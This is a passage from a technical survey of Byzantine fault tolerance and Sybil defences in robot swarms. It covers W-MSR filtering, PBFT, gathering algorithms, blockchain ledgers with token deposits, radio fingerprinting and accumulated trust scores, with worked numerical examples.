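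Flocking drones are an example of the latter. In *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020), each drone discards extreme positions, then calculates its acceleration from the relative positions and velocities of its remaining neighbours. The network again has to be (2F+1)-robust, but flying in formation does not by itself ensure this. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) explains that robustness is difficult to ensure because it depends on the positions of all the robots, whereas the filter needs only local information.

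Earlier work on leader-follower control assumed that robots could hold a formation already known to be robust, which may be impossible in a narrow corridor. Lee and Panagou let the formation change shape. Their controller turns the marking test into a smooth function of the robots' positions, so it can calculate how each movement would affect the result. It then changes the planned movements as little as possible while keeping the network above the required robustness. The smooth function always underestimates the real result, so any network that passes the smooth version also passes the real test. They tested the controller in simulation and on physical robots.

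This method requires the robots to stay close together. For example, robots with a radio range of 9 metres might drive through a corridor in single file, evenly spaced, with the leaders in front. With F = 1, each follower has to receive values from the three robots ahead of it, so the spacing must be less than 3 metres. With F = 2, it has to receive values from five, so the spacing must be less than 1.8 metres. In the drone simulations described earlier, crowded swarms were also easier to crash with a false satellite position, so keeping robots close enough to filter out false values may make them more vulnerable to that attack.

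*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) presents a method that lets each robot use only local information to decide how to move. The method relies on a condition that involves only the smallest number of neighbours any honest robot has. Conditions of this kind are convenient but demanding. For example, a simple one for a fleet of 20 is that the network is 3-robust if every robot has at least 12 neighbours. The smaller of any two separate groups has at most ten members, so a robot in it has at most nine neighbours inside the group and at least three outside. Giving every robot 12 neighbours takes at least 120 links, while a network designed in advance, starting from five fully connected robots, needs only 55.

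Some missions can't keep robots that close together. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) has robots choose the positions that make resilient communication most likely, without guaranteeing it. This lets a survey team spread out more, but an attacker who can choose when to strike may wait until the network is weak.

An attacking robot can also weaken the network by driving out of range, if the fleet's robustness depends on links to that robot. Lee and Panagou define a malicious robot as one that breaks the rule for updating its shared value, so their definition does not cover attacks made through movement alone.

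## Exact agreement and shared ledgers

W-MSR may leave small differences between the honest robots' values. These are acceptable when the robots are agreeing on an altitude, but not when they have to pick one item from a list. If half the fleet thinks robot 3 owns a job and the other half thinks robot 4 does, averaging gives 3.5, which matches no robot, and both robots or neither may turn up. The same problem arises when the fleet chooses a leader or records which of two robots asked first for a charger.

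Rounding does not help. Two robots that hold 13.499 and 13.501 almost agree, but one rounds to 13 and the other to 14.

*Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) defines exact agreement on a choice between two options by three conditions: all honest robots decide on the same option, at least one honest robot proposed that option, and every honest robot decides in finite time.

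### One liar among three robots

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, use an example of three generals, one of whom is a traitor, to explain the main difficulty of reaching agreement. The argument also applies to robots that exchange unsigned messages. Suppose robot A tells robots B and C to leave a building by the north or the south exit, and B and C then tell each other which order they received. If B and C are both honest, they must use the same exit, and if A is honest, every honest robot must follow A's order.

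Suppose A is honest and orders "north", but C is Byzantine and tells B that A said "south". B has to go north, because A is honest.

Now suppose A is Byzantine and sends "north" to B and "south" to C. C honestly tells B that A said "south". B has received the same messages as before, so it goes north again. C has received "south" from A and a report of "north" from B, so by the same reasoning it goes south. The two honest robots leave by different exits, and no other rule can prevent this, because neither can tell which of the other two is lying.

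The result extends to larger fleets. Suppose some protocol let six robots agree even if two of them were Byzantine. Three computers could then each run the programs of two robots. One Byzantine computer would control only two of the six robots, so the honest computers would agree, which the three-robot argument rules out. In general, a fleet needs at least 3F+1 robots to withstand F Byzantine ones.

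Four robots are enough for F = 1. A sends its order to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it heard to the other two, then takes the majority of the three versions it has. If A sends "north" to B and D but "south" to C, all three end up with two votes for north and one for south. If A is honest and D lies, B and C still have two correct versions each.

For larger F, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm repeats the relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. One order takes 9 messages among four robots with F = 1, 156 among seven with F = 2, and 3,609 among ten with F = 3.

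The same limit applies to approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues prove that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two thirds of them to be loyal.

The robots also need enough separate routes for their messages. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems*, give simple proofs that both exact and approximate agreement require a connectivity of at least 2F+1, meaning that splitting the network requires removing at least 2F+1 robots. If A can reach B only through 2F relays, F of them may lie and deliver a different version of a message from the other F, and B cannot tell which is right. With 2F+1 separate routes, most of the versions B receives are correct.

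### How radio, signatures and delays change the limits

These limits assume that a robot can equivocate, that messages are unsigned and that they arrive within a known time. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Messages | Delays | Robots needed | Network needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unsigned | Known maximum | 3F+1 | Connectivity 2F+1 |
| Broadcast, all neighbours hear the same | Known maximum | 2F+1 | Connectivity ⌊3F/2⌋+1, at least 2F neighbours each |
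| Signed | Known maximum | F+2 | Honest robots connected to one another |
| Signed | Unpredictable | 3F+1 | Honest robots' messages eventually arrive |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The 2F+1 robots in the second row are enough only if every robot hears every other. With fewer than F+2 robots, there may not be two honest robots to agree with each other.

Signatures help because they expose equivocation. Once B and C find that A has signed two different orders, they both follow a default such as "stay where you are". But F+2 robots are enough only for agreeing on what one robot ordered. If the robots vote on their own preferences, the honest ones have to outnumber the dishonest ones, which takes at least 2F+1 robots.

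Radio broadcasts help even without signatures. Khan and colleagues describe five robots in a ring, each hearing only its two neighbours. Robot 1 sends a message to robot 4 by two routes, through robots 2 and 3 and through robot 5. If the two copies match, robot 4 can rely on them, since at most one robot is Byzantine. If robot 3 alters its copy, robot 2 overhears this and reports it to robot 1. Robot 1 cannot tell whether robot 2 or robot 3 is lying, but one of them must be, so robot 5 is honest and robot 1 can trust whatever robot 4 sends through it.

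W-MSR would not guarantee agreement in this ring, because the ring is not 2-robust. The general algorithm needs fewer links, but it requires the robots to know the whole network and takes far longer. It runs one phase for every possible set of up to F suspects, and each phase takes as many rounds as there are robots. Twenty robots with F = 3 would need 1,351 phases and 27,020 rounds, which is 45 minutes at ten rounds a second. Khan and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for networks with connectivity of at least 2F.

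The assumption that all neighbours hear the same broadcast can also fail. Lamport and colleagues point out that even on a shared wire, a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1. A Byzantine robot might similarly reach only some neighbours by aiming its antenna or transmitting weakly. Khan and colleagues therefore also work out the limits for fleets in which only some Byzantine robots can equivocate.

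### Why agreement may never finish

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if there is no limit on how long messages take, any protocol for exact agreement that makes no random choices may run forever. This holds even if only one computer is faulty and it crashes rather than lies.

Suppose five robots are voting between two candidates for leader. Four votes are split evenly, and robot 5's vote has not arrived. If the others wait and robot 5 has crashed, they wait forever. If they set a time limit, robot 5's vote may reach two of them just before the limit and the other two just after it, so they count different votes. They could hold another vote on whether to count the late one, but messages in that vote may be late too.

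The theorem implies that an endless run is possible, but not that one is likely. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer later examined which timing assumptions make agreement possible and how many faults each allows.

A widely used solution ensures that the robots never disagree, however late messages arrive, and relies on timing only to finish. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents PBFT, a protocol that works this way and eventually finishes as long as delays do not grow indefinitely. An attacker who jams the radio can therefore stop the robots from deciding but cannot make them reach conflicting decisions. Some earlier systems were less safe, because an attacker could delay honest computers until the others took them for faulty and excluded them. Castro and Liskov note that delaying an honest computer is generally easier than taking it over.

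### One decision in PBFT

PBFT keeps the same numbered list of requests on every honest machine. Suppose robots 0 to 3 keep this list for a fleet, with F = 1 and robot 0 as leader. Robots 5 and 6 request the same charger.

1. Robot 5 signs a request for the charger and sends it to robot 0.
2. Robot 0 gives the request the next free number, 41, and sends a signed message with this number and a hash of the request to robots 1, 2 and 3. This is the "pre-prepare" message.
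3. Robots 1, 2 and 3 check the signatures and check that they have not already accepted a different request as number 41. Each then sends a signed "prepare" message to the other three list-keepers.
4. A robot that has the leader's message and matching "prepare" messages from two different robots, which may include its own, sends a signed "commit" message to the others.
5. A robot that has three matching "commit" messages, including its own, carries out the request once it has dealt with all the earlier ones. It assigns the charger and replies to robot 5.
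6. Robot 5 drives to the charger once two robots have sent it the same reply, because at most one of them can be lying.

Robot 6's request becomes number 42, so every honest robot finds the charger already taken.

Two different requests cannot both become number 41. Each would need the support of three of the four robots, and any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of those two is honest, and an honest robot supports only one request per number. The "prepare" stage settles the order under one leader, and the "commit" stage preserves that order when the leader changes.

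If robot 0 ignores the request, robot 5 sends it to all four robots. They pass it on to robot 0, and if nothing happens, they make robot 1 the leader.

Signatures alone do not reduce the number of robots here, because a silent robot may only be slow. With $n$ robots, the protocol has to go on after hearing from $n-F$ of them. The F missing robots may all be honest, and F of those that answered may be lying. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if

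$$n - 2F > F$$

which means at least 3F+1 robots.

With $n$ robots, steps 2 to 4 take $2n(n-1)$ separate messages, which is 24 for four robots and 1,860 for 31. If every robot hears every broadcast, $2n$ transmissions are enough, which is 8 for four robots and 62 for 31. Castro and Liskov found that a file system protected by PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary one, but the extra messages would slow down a robot fleet with a slow radio more. PBFT suits occasional decisions, such as which robot gets a charger, better than steering.

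A large fleet can send fewer messages by letting a small committee keep the list, but an attacker then needs to control fewer robots. Suppose 10 robots in a fleet of 100 are Byzantine. A random committee of four can withstand only one Byzantine robot (F = 1), and it has a 4.9% chance of containing two or more. A committee of 13 can withstand four, and its chance of containing more than that is only 0.3%.

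These chances hold only if an attacker cannot choose which robots to take over. Castro and Liskov assume that the machines running PBFT fail independently, and they recommend different software, passwords and administrators for each one. A fleet with the same software on every robot does not meet this condition.

### When the fleet splits

Suppose ten robots use PBFT with F = 3, so each decision needs seven of them. If six robots are in one hall and four in another, and the two groups lose contact, neither group can decide anything. If the split is seven and three, the seven can still make decisions unless one of them is Byzantine and stays silent.

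The robots could avoid this by counting only those still in contact, but then the four in one hall would need only three votes. If the fleet's three Byzantine robots are all in that hall, they can approve any decision by themselves. Even without an attacker, the two groups could give the same job to different robots.

PBFT is designed to stop rather than risk such conflicts. When the groups reconnect, the robots continue from the same list. An attacker who jams the corridor between the halls can therefore hold up every shared decision, so each robot needs instructions for that case, such as to finish its current job and take no new one.

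### Meeting at one point

Robots can also reach agreement by moving, without sending messages. In the gathering problem, all honest robots have to meet at one point and stay there, while Byzantine robots can go anywhere. The usual model assumes that the robots look alike, remember nothing, and share no map or compass. Each one repeatedly looks at where the others are, picks a destination and drives there.

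The result depends heavily on who moves when. If all robots move at the same time, 3F+1 of them can withstand F Byzantine ones. In round-robin scheduling, the robots take turns in a fixed order, and until recently the known methods withstood only one Byzantine robot, however large the fleet. Frei, Sudo and Wada (2026), in *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling*, proved in November that a simple rule withstands F Byzantine robots whenever

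$$n \ge 4F^2$$

Under the rule, called ToMax, a robot drives to the point with the most robots, or stays put if it is already there. If several points tie for the most, it drives to one of them other than its own.

If two of 16 robots are Byzantine, their places in the turn order divide the 14 honest robots into at most two groups whose members take consecutive turns. After the first round, the members of each group stand together, and from then on they either all move or all stay.

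If a group of five or more moves, its new point has at least five more robots than any other point. Each Byzantine robot can reduce this lead by at most two per turn, by leaving for the point with the next most robots. Together they can reduce it by four before the group's next turn, and by then all the other honest robots have come to the same point. So a group that keeps moving forever has at most four members.

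Two such groups would have only eight members, so at least one group must stop. At least ten robots stop, and Frei and colleagues prove that honest robots that stop for good all stand at the same point. Ten is a majority of 16, so any honest robot still moving joins them.

The strategy can fail if the robots do not move in a fixed order. Frei and colleagues show this with a counterexample to an earlier paper, which had claimed that the strategy works for any odd number of robots from five upwards with one Byzantine robot, as long as the robots move one at a time and all keep getting turns. Suppose two honest robots stand at P and two at Q, and the Byzantine robot moves twice in each cycle. It goes to P just before the two robots there take their turns, and to Q just before the other two take theirs. Every honest robot is then in the largest group when its turn comes, so it never moves.

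Frei and colleagues also prove that no rule in their model works if half or more of the robots are Byzantine, and ToMax can fail with fewer. With ten robots, four of them Byzantine, the attacker can keep two honest robots driving back and forth between two points forever while the other four honest robots stay at a third point.

In a fleet of 100 robots, ToMax is guaranteed to withstand five Byzantine robots and cannot withstand 34. Nobody knows where between these numbers it starts to fail, or whether another rule could withstand a fixed share of Byzantine robots in the fleet under round-robin scheduling.

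The proofs also assume that every robot counts exactly how many robots stand at each point, always reaches its destination and can share a point with others. Real robots take up space, so they would have to gather in an area instead, and their sensors would have to count robots that block one another from view. The proofs further assume that Byzantine robots move only on their turn, which a robot under an attacker's control has no reason to do.

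### A ledger kept by the swarm

Robots can also agree on a shared list of observations, and a blockchain is one way to keep it. A blockchain groups the entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. Every robot keeps a copy and signs its own entries. A smart contract is a program stored on the chain. The robots all run it on the same entries in the same order, so they all get the same result.

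Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo tested this in simulation in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020). The robots drove across a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share was white. A smart contract combined their readings, and the swarm reached consensus despite Byzantine robots. W-MSR, run for comparison, failed once there were more than F attackers, real or invented. The chain grew to an average of 6.8 megabytes, which many robots can store, but the robots have to exchange a few kilobytes per second to keep their copies up to date.

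Unlike PBFT, these blockchains keep running when the swarm splits. Robots out of contact with each other can add different blocks, which creates a fork, or two conflicting versions of the chain. In the 2020 experiments, robots earned the right to add a block by solving a computing puzzle. When two groups met again, they kept the longer chain and discarded the shorter one.

Later swarms mostly use proof of authority, in which listed robots take turns adding blocks and don't use battery power solving puzzles. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, explain that after adding a block, a robot must wait until others have added more than half as many blocks as there are listed robots. If 12 robots split into groups of nine and three, the group of three can add at most three blocks before it has to stop, while the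 group of nine can continue.

Even three blocks from the smaller group can cause trouble if they assign a job to robot 2 while the larger group assigns it to robot 8. When the groups meet, the robots keep the chain with the higher score, which will normally be the longer one from the larger group. Robot 2's assignment then disappears from the record, but robot 2 may already have done the job. Robots should therefore treat the newest blocks as provisional.

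### Deposits that punish outliers

The contract can limit repeated false readings by charging a robot for each reading it sends. Zakir and colleagues describe a scheme by Strobel and co-workers in which a robot deposits tokens with every estimate. If the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current mean, the robot earns tokens. Otherwise it gets nothing, so a robot that keeps sending outliers eventually runs out of tokens and cannot send any more. Extra identities help an attacker only if they come with tokens.

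Zakir and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulated swarm that started with eight robots and could grow, on a floor that was 25% white. Every two minutes they added a robot that always reported 0%, and the estimate still converged to the correct value. But when half of the original robots were Byzantine, they pulled the mean towards 0. The contract then rejected the newly added robots as outliers, even though all of them were honest, because their readings of about 25% were too far from the mean.

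An attacker can also stay just inside the limit, because everyone can read the contract. In another test, Byzantine robots always reported 9 points less than the current mean. Suppose a share $s$ of all reports comes from such robots, and the honest robots always report exactly 25%. The mean $m$ settles where

$$m = s\,(m-9) + (1-s)\times 25, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 25 - \frac{9s}{1-s}$$

If a third of the reports are false, the swarm settles on 20.5%, and if half are false, it settles on 16%. When more than about 53% are false, the mean falls below 15% and the contract starts to reject the honest robots, while the Byzantine robots never lose a token.

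Zakir and colleagues propose letting the robots vote on which robots to remove. Each robot uses a private test to list the robots it suspects, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can vote only after they have contributed a set number of valid estimates.

This waiting period made a large difference in simulations that started with 12 honest robots. Pairs of Byzantine robots joined at growing intervals, and two more joined each time the swarm removed a robot. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, the Byzantine robots voted out the honest ones and in some runs made up the whole swarm. The chain could also stall because too few of the original robots were left to add blocks. When newcomers had to contribute ten estimates first, the Byzantine share peaked at 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more attackers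 joined.

The swarm also removed honest robots. It mainly tested for robots that sent nearly identical estimates, on the theory that they were colluding, but honest robots also send similar estimates once they begin to agree. Each setting had only ten simulated runs, plus one run with eight real robots. The experimenters controlled how many robots joined, so an attacker could not flood the swarm with invented ones.

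### Swarm Oracle

A blockchain oracle is a service that supplies a blockchain with facts about the outside world. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built one from 12 small robots that kept their own blockchain. The robots had to find the one valuable landmark among three coloured ones and agree on its colour. Their cheap cameras each recorded colours slightly differently.

Each report contains a colour reading, a vote on whether the landmark is valuable, and a deposit of a fixed share of the robot's tokens. The contract groups similar readings into one proposal. Once the deposits on a proposal reach two thirds of what all the robots could deposit on it, the contract adopts the vote backed by more tokens.

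Suppose each of the 12 robots has 30 tokens and deposits 10 per report. A decision needs 80 deposited tokens, or eight reports. If six robots vote one way and two the other, the two lose their deposits to the six. The contract also creates 120 new tokens and divides them among the six winners. Each winner now has 53.3 tokens, each loser has 20, and each of the four robots that did not report still has 30. The total has risen from 360 to 480, so the share held by each robot that did not report falls from 8.3% to 6.25%. This penalises attackers who refuse to vote, but also honest robots that were stuck or slow.

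Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with the real robots over about 22.5 hours. In most trials, one to four robots attacked by lying, staying silent, doing both, or physically getting in the way. The swarm rejected every proposal the attackers started. With up to three attackers, the error stayed below 20, much as it did without an attack. On this scale, black and white are about 442 apart. A plain average of all the reports had a large error when attackers lied. One or two attackers increased the time to agreement by less than 50%, but three or four increased it sharply.

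The trials with four attackers went slightly beyond what theory guarantees, because withstanding four Byzantine robots takes 13 robots and the swarm had 12. If four attackers and four honest robots report on a proposal, the vote is tied, and a mistake by one honest robot can give the attackers a majority.

This happened in 5 of 400 longer simulated trials, all with four attackers. The attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens, so the reward system strengthened them when it was meant to weaken them. The paper's plots omit these five trials. In the other trials, the time per agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five agreements, and the number of reports fell from 22 to 13. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists recovery time in fleets among the topics that still need research, and these trials are a rare measurement of it.

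Unlike W-MSR, Swarm Oracle counts tokens across the whole swarm, so attackers gain no extra votes by crowding around one robot. They may still be able to cut that robot off from the other robots' reports.

Communication used few resources but was slow. The robots exchanged data only when within about 15 centimetres of one another and added a block roughly every 10 seconds. A new block took 5.5 seconds on average to reach a robot, and a drone flying at 10 m/s would cover 55 metres in that time.

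### A correct record of a wrong reading

A blockchain secures a robot swarm's shared record as long as the attackers stay below the protocol's limit. No robot can alter another's signed report or spend the same tokens twice, and investigators can later see who reported what. The title of Strobel and colleagues' paper, "Blockchain technology secures robot swarms", is accurate in that sense, but the blockchain does not show that a report was true. Lamport and colleagues made the same point about their own solution in 1982. It can ensure that all computers use the same input, but a faulty sensor may still supply a meaningless one.

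The error figures for Swarm Oracle have a related limitation. Pacheco and colleagues didn't know what colour the cameras should have recorded for the landmark, so they compared each agreement with the average reading of the robots that were not attacking. If a lamp had tinted every camera's view in the same way, the measured error would have stayed small. Contracts that reward agreement would also penalize a robot with a better camera, because its correct reading would be the outlier.

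Robots can also earn tokens without taking their own readings. All reports are public, so a robot can wait, copy the reading of a well-regarded robot and collect the reward. If several robots do this, one mistaken reading looks like several independent ones. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots submit encrypted readings and reveal them only after reporting has closed. This prevents copying from the ledger, but colluding robots can still agree on a false reading in advance.

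Physical attacks leave even less evidence. In the real trials, three or four attackers could form a wall in front of the valuable landmark and shine blue lights at the other robots' cameras. They delayed agreement as much as the attackers that combined lying with silence, but they lost tokens more slowly because the ledger recorded only the robots' reports, which didn't include who was blocking the way. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that the robots could also report obstruction and agree on who was responsible, but those reports would depend on the same cameras.

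## Invented robots, radio fingerprints and trust scores

Every guarantee against up to F Byzantine robots depends on counting robots correctly. A robot that identifies its neighbours only by radio counts the names it receives, so it can count one machine as many robots if that machine transmits under many names. This is called a Sybil attack, and it can be as easy as changing the sender's address in each Wi-Fi packet.

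### One radio, three robots

W-MSR, the averaging rule that discards outliers, can fail when there are more than F liars. In the earlier example with four honest robots and F = 1, one radio could pose as three robots that all report 100. Each honest robot would discard only one of those reports, and all four would eventually reach 100.

Exact agreement fails in the same way. In PBFT with F = 1, four robots keep the list of decisions, and any three of them can approve a decision. If three of the four identities belong to the same radio, its owner can approve any decision alone.

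Raising F to 3 would stop this attacker only until it invented another robot. Often one invented robot is enough to defeat W-MSR. *Spoof Resilient Coordination in Distributed and Robust Robotic Networks* (Renganathan, Fathian and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a network only just meets W-MSR's condition for F attackers, one attacker in the right place can defeat the rule by inventing F robots. *Spoof Resilient Coordination for Distributed Multi-Robot Systems* (Renganathan and Summers, 2017) simulates six honest robots and an attacker that always reports 300, in a network built for F = 1. W-MSR kept the honest robots within the range of their starting values, but when the attacker added one invented robot, all six ended up at 300.

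### Why an open fleet cannot count its members

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argues that a large system open to strangers cannot, in practice, prevent an attacker from inventing identities unless a central authority vouches for them. Without such an authority, a robot can either test newcomers itself or rely on other robots that have already accepted them.

Two unknown robots can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. The puzzles have to be easy enough for the slowest honest robot, so an attacker whose computer is 50 times as fast as that robot's can pass as 50 robots. The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to solve puzzles one after another, each under a new name, without limit.

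A storage test avoids the timing problem. The tester gives each newcomer a large amount of unique data and keeps asking for random pieces of it, so an attacker that runs out of space eventually fails. But the test works only if the data fills most of each robot's storage, which leaves little for its job.

Relying on other robots adds weaknesses. If a fleet admits any newcomer that three members vouch for, three attackers can vouch for as many invented robots as they like. So can one machine that has already passed the test under three names. Honest members can also vouch for invented robots if they test at different times. In a fleet of 60 honest robots, an attacker no more powerful than the weakest of them could obtain 20 identities by taking the test from three robots at a time, using a new name for each group.

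Another defense against invented robots is to base influence on resources instead of the number of names. Bitcoin ties influence to computing power, so extra names bring no advantage, but whoever has the most computing power has the most influence. The token deposits on robot ledgers work on the same principle.

A central authority helps only if it gives each robot exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. This is easy for a warehouse operator that unpacks its own robots, but much harder for a city that wants to coordinate every delivery robot on its streets.

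Douceur's argument assumes that computers have no information about one another except the messages they exchange. Robots can also use physical evidence, because each one occupies a particular place and its radio signal arrives from there.

### How a radio fingerprint works

Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, use the direction of radio signals to find invented robots. In their system, drones serve ground robots, called clients, that report where they are. A drone checks each client in five steps:

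1. The drone spins in place while it receives the client's packets. The movement lets two small antennas measure directions almost as well as a large array of antennas would.
2. The drone calculates how much signal power arrives from each direction. A client in a room might produce one peak at 40 degrees, where its signal arrives directly, and another at 60 degrees, where the signal bounces off a wall. This profile is the client's fingerprint.
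3. The drone checks whether there is a peak in the direction of the client's reported position. The result is an honesty score $h_i$ between 0 and 1.
4. The drone compares the fingerprint with that of every other client. A similarity score $s_{ij}$ close to 1 means that clients $i$ and $j$ seem to be transmitting from the same place.
5. The drone combines the scores into a confidence value:

$$a_i = h_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - s_{ij})$$

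Suppose an honest client has an honesty score of 0.9 and similarity scores of 0.05 and 0.02 with two others. Its confidence value is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84. An invented client with the same honesty score, but a similarity score of 0.95 with each of two other invented clients, has a confidence value of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002. The attacker's real identity also gets a low value, because it shares its fingerprint with the invented clients. Inventing more clients from one antenna makes them easier to detect, since each one adds another match.

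The drone can multiply each client's influence by its confidence value, or ignore every client below a threshold such as 0.5. Weighting suits tasks like choosing where to hover. A delivery drone needs a threshold, because flying partway to a client that may not exist is useless.

### Detection rates

Gil and colleagues used ordinary Wi-Fi cards on two small quadrotors and ten iRobot Create ground robots. They ran the detection tests in a room with walls and obstacles. One drone checked either ten honest clients, or nine honest clients and an attacker that added two to nine fake clients. For comparison, they also tested a simpler method that looks only for clients with similar signal strength.

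| Attacker | Fakes caught by fingerprint | Honest clients flagged | Fakes caught by signal strength | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Changing its power for each fake | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

Changing the transmission power disrupts the simpler method but does not change the fingerprint. The drone uses the ratio between the signals at its two antennas, and doubling the power doubles both signals, so the ratio stays the same.

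The fingerprints also improved the drones' positioning and deliveries. In 12 runs, two drones had to hover close to their clients while an attacker invented extra ones. Without protection, the invented clients drew the drones an average of 3.77 metres from the best positions, compared with 0.02 metres when the drones weighted clients by confidence. In a delivery test with two real clients and six false locations, a drone that accepted every location flew 41.8 metres on average. Checking signal strength cut this to 20.9 metres and checking fingerprints cut it to 12.1, close to the 10.9 metres needed to serve only the real clients.

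### When fingerprints fail

Fingerprints can fail when two robots stand in nearly the same direction from the receiver. Gil and colleagues tested this in a chamber that absorbs reflections, with an honest client and an attacker 12 metres from the drone. When the two were in line, their fingerprints were practically identical, and the drone mistook the honest client for a fake. An angle of 3 degrees between them was enough for the drone to tell them apart. In an ordinary room, the drone could tell them apart even when they were in line, because their signals bounced off the walls differently.

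Drones in open sky have few reflections to help tell their fingerprints apart. At 100 metres, 3 degrees spans about 5 metres, so an attacker could fly directly behind an honest drone to make the receiver ignore the honest one. A second receiver in another direction would measure two different fingerprints and could correct the mistake.

Each attacker in the tests also had only one antenna. An attacker with three transmitters in different places would produce three different fingerprints, and all three could pass if each transmitter were in the direction its invented robot claimed. Fingerprints would still make the attack more expensive, since every invented robot would need its own radio in a plausible place.

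### Removing the fakes before averaging

A real attacker that uses only its own name has a unique fingerprint, so it passes the check and can still report false values. Renganathan and colleagues therefore have each robot first remove neighbours with matching fingerprints and then apply W-MSR to the rest. If the fingerprints contain no noise, there are at most F real attackers, and the network meets W-MSR's usual condition, the honest robots reach agreement despite any number of invented robots.

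Noise can make the fleet misjudge some neighbours. Renganathan and colleagues calculate the worst possible error rate from only the average fingerprint and its spread, and this rate falls as robots move farther apart. They tried the method on seven small rolling robots that had to form a hexagon, and it isolated the attacker and the robot it had invented. But one computer tracked all the robots with a webcam and controlled the honest ones, so the experiment tested the averaging rule and not radio fingerprints.

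Removing a fake robot does not undo its effect on the average, so late detection leaves lasting damage. In the simulations by Renganathan and Summers, the final error grew with the delay, and an attacker with many neighbours did more harm than one with few. The robots could repair the damage after a delay of seven rounds by storing old messages and subtracting what the fakes had contributed. This takes memory and may be cumbersome in a complicated network.

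### Adding up noisy evidence

A single check wrongly flags 3 to 6% of honest robots, so it makes sense to collect evidence over many messages before deciding whom to ignore. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, worked out what this can guarantee. Each message from robot $j$ to robot $i$ comes with a piece of evidence $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, for example from a radio fingerprint. Values above 0.5 suggest that the sender is honest, and values below 0.5 that it is not. Robot $i$ adds up the differences from 0.5:

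$$T_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \left( e_{ij}(k) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right)$$

It includes robot $j$ in its average whenever this trust score is zero or higher. In the following example, B is honest and C is an attacker.

| Message | Evidence for B | B's trust score | Evidence for C | C's trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
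| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

After one message the robot has judged both neighbours wrongly, and from the second message on it judges both correctly. Such mistakes become rarer as evidence accumulates. If a neighbour's evidence differs from 0.5 by $d$ on average, in the right direction, the chance of misjudging that neighbour after $n$ messages is at most

$$e^{-2nd^2}$$

If an attacker's evidence averages 0.3, this limit is 1.8% after 50 messages and 0.03% after 100. If it averages 0.43, the limit is still 38% after 100 messages and 5.3% after 300.

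This method can work even when attackers outnumber honest robots. W-MSR compares values with one another, so enough attackers can make a false value look normal. With trust scores, each robot judges every neighbour separately, using physical evidence rather than agreement with other neighbours. If a robot has two honest neighbours and 20 attackers whose scores each average 0.3, the chance that it still trusts any attacker after 100 messages from each is at most 0.7%.

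The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The evidence is right on average, above 0.5 for honest robots and below 0.5 for attackers.
- Each piece of evidence is independent of the others.
- The honest robots form a connected network without relying on attackers to relay their messages.
- All values have a known limit, so a robot can reject impossible ones.

The honest robots then all judge their neighbours correctly after some finite time and reach agreement. Attackers can shift the agreed value before that time, so Yemini and colleagues limit the shift by having the robots collect evidence for a while before they start averaging. A longer wait reduces the expected error exponentially. The survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) lists a similar guarantee that robots searching together for the best solution to a shared problem will reach the one that is best for the honest robots.

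Robots can judge one another faster if they share opinions. According to REACT Lab's *Resilience in Multi-Robot Coordination*, when robots move around at random and use second-hand reports from trusted neighbours, the time they need to judge the whole team doesn't depend on its size. Without such reports, the time grows with the logarithm of the team's size. But a robot that wrongly trusts an attacker at the start may also believe the attacker's reports about others.

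### Trust combined with confidence

Waiting before averaging has a practical drawback, because nobody knows in advance how long the robots need to wait. Ballotta and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025 that lets robots start at once but rely mainly on their own starting values at first:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_t\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_t) \sum_j w_{ij}(t)\,x_j(t), \qquad \lambda_t = c\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

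The sum gives equal weight to robot $i$ and each neighbour it currently trusts. The weight $\lambda_t$ reflects how unsure the robot still is about its neighbours. With $c = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.015$, the starting value's weight is 90% in the first update, 20% after 100 rounds and 4.5% after 200. If a robot starts at 10 and attackers raise its trusted average to 50 in the first round, it moves only to 14.

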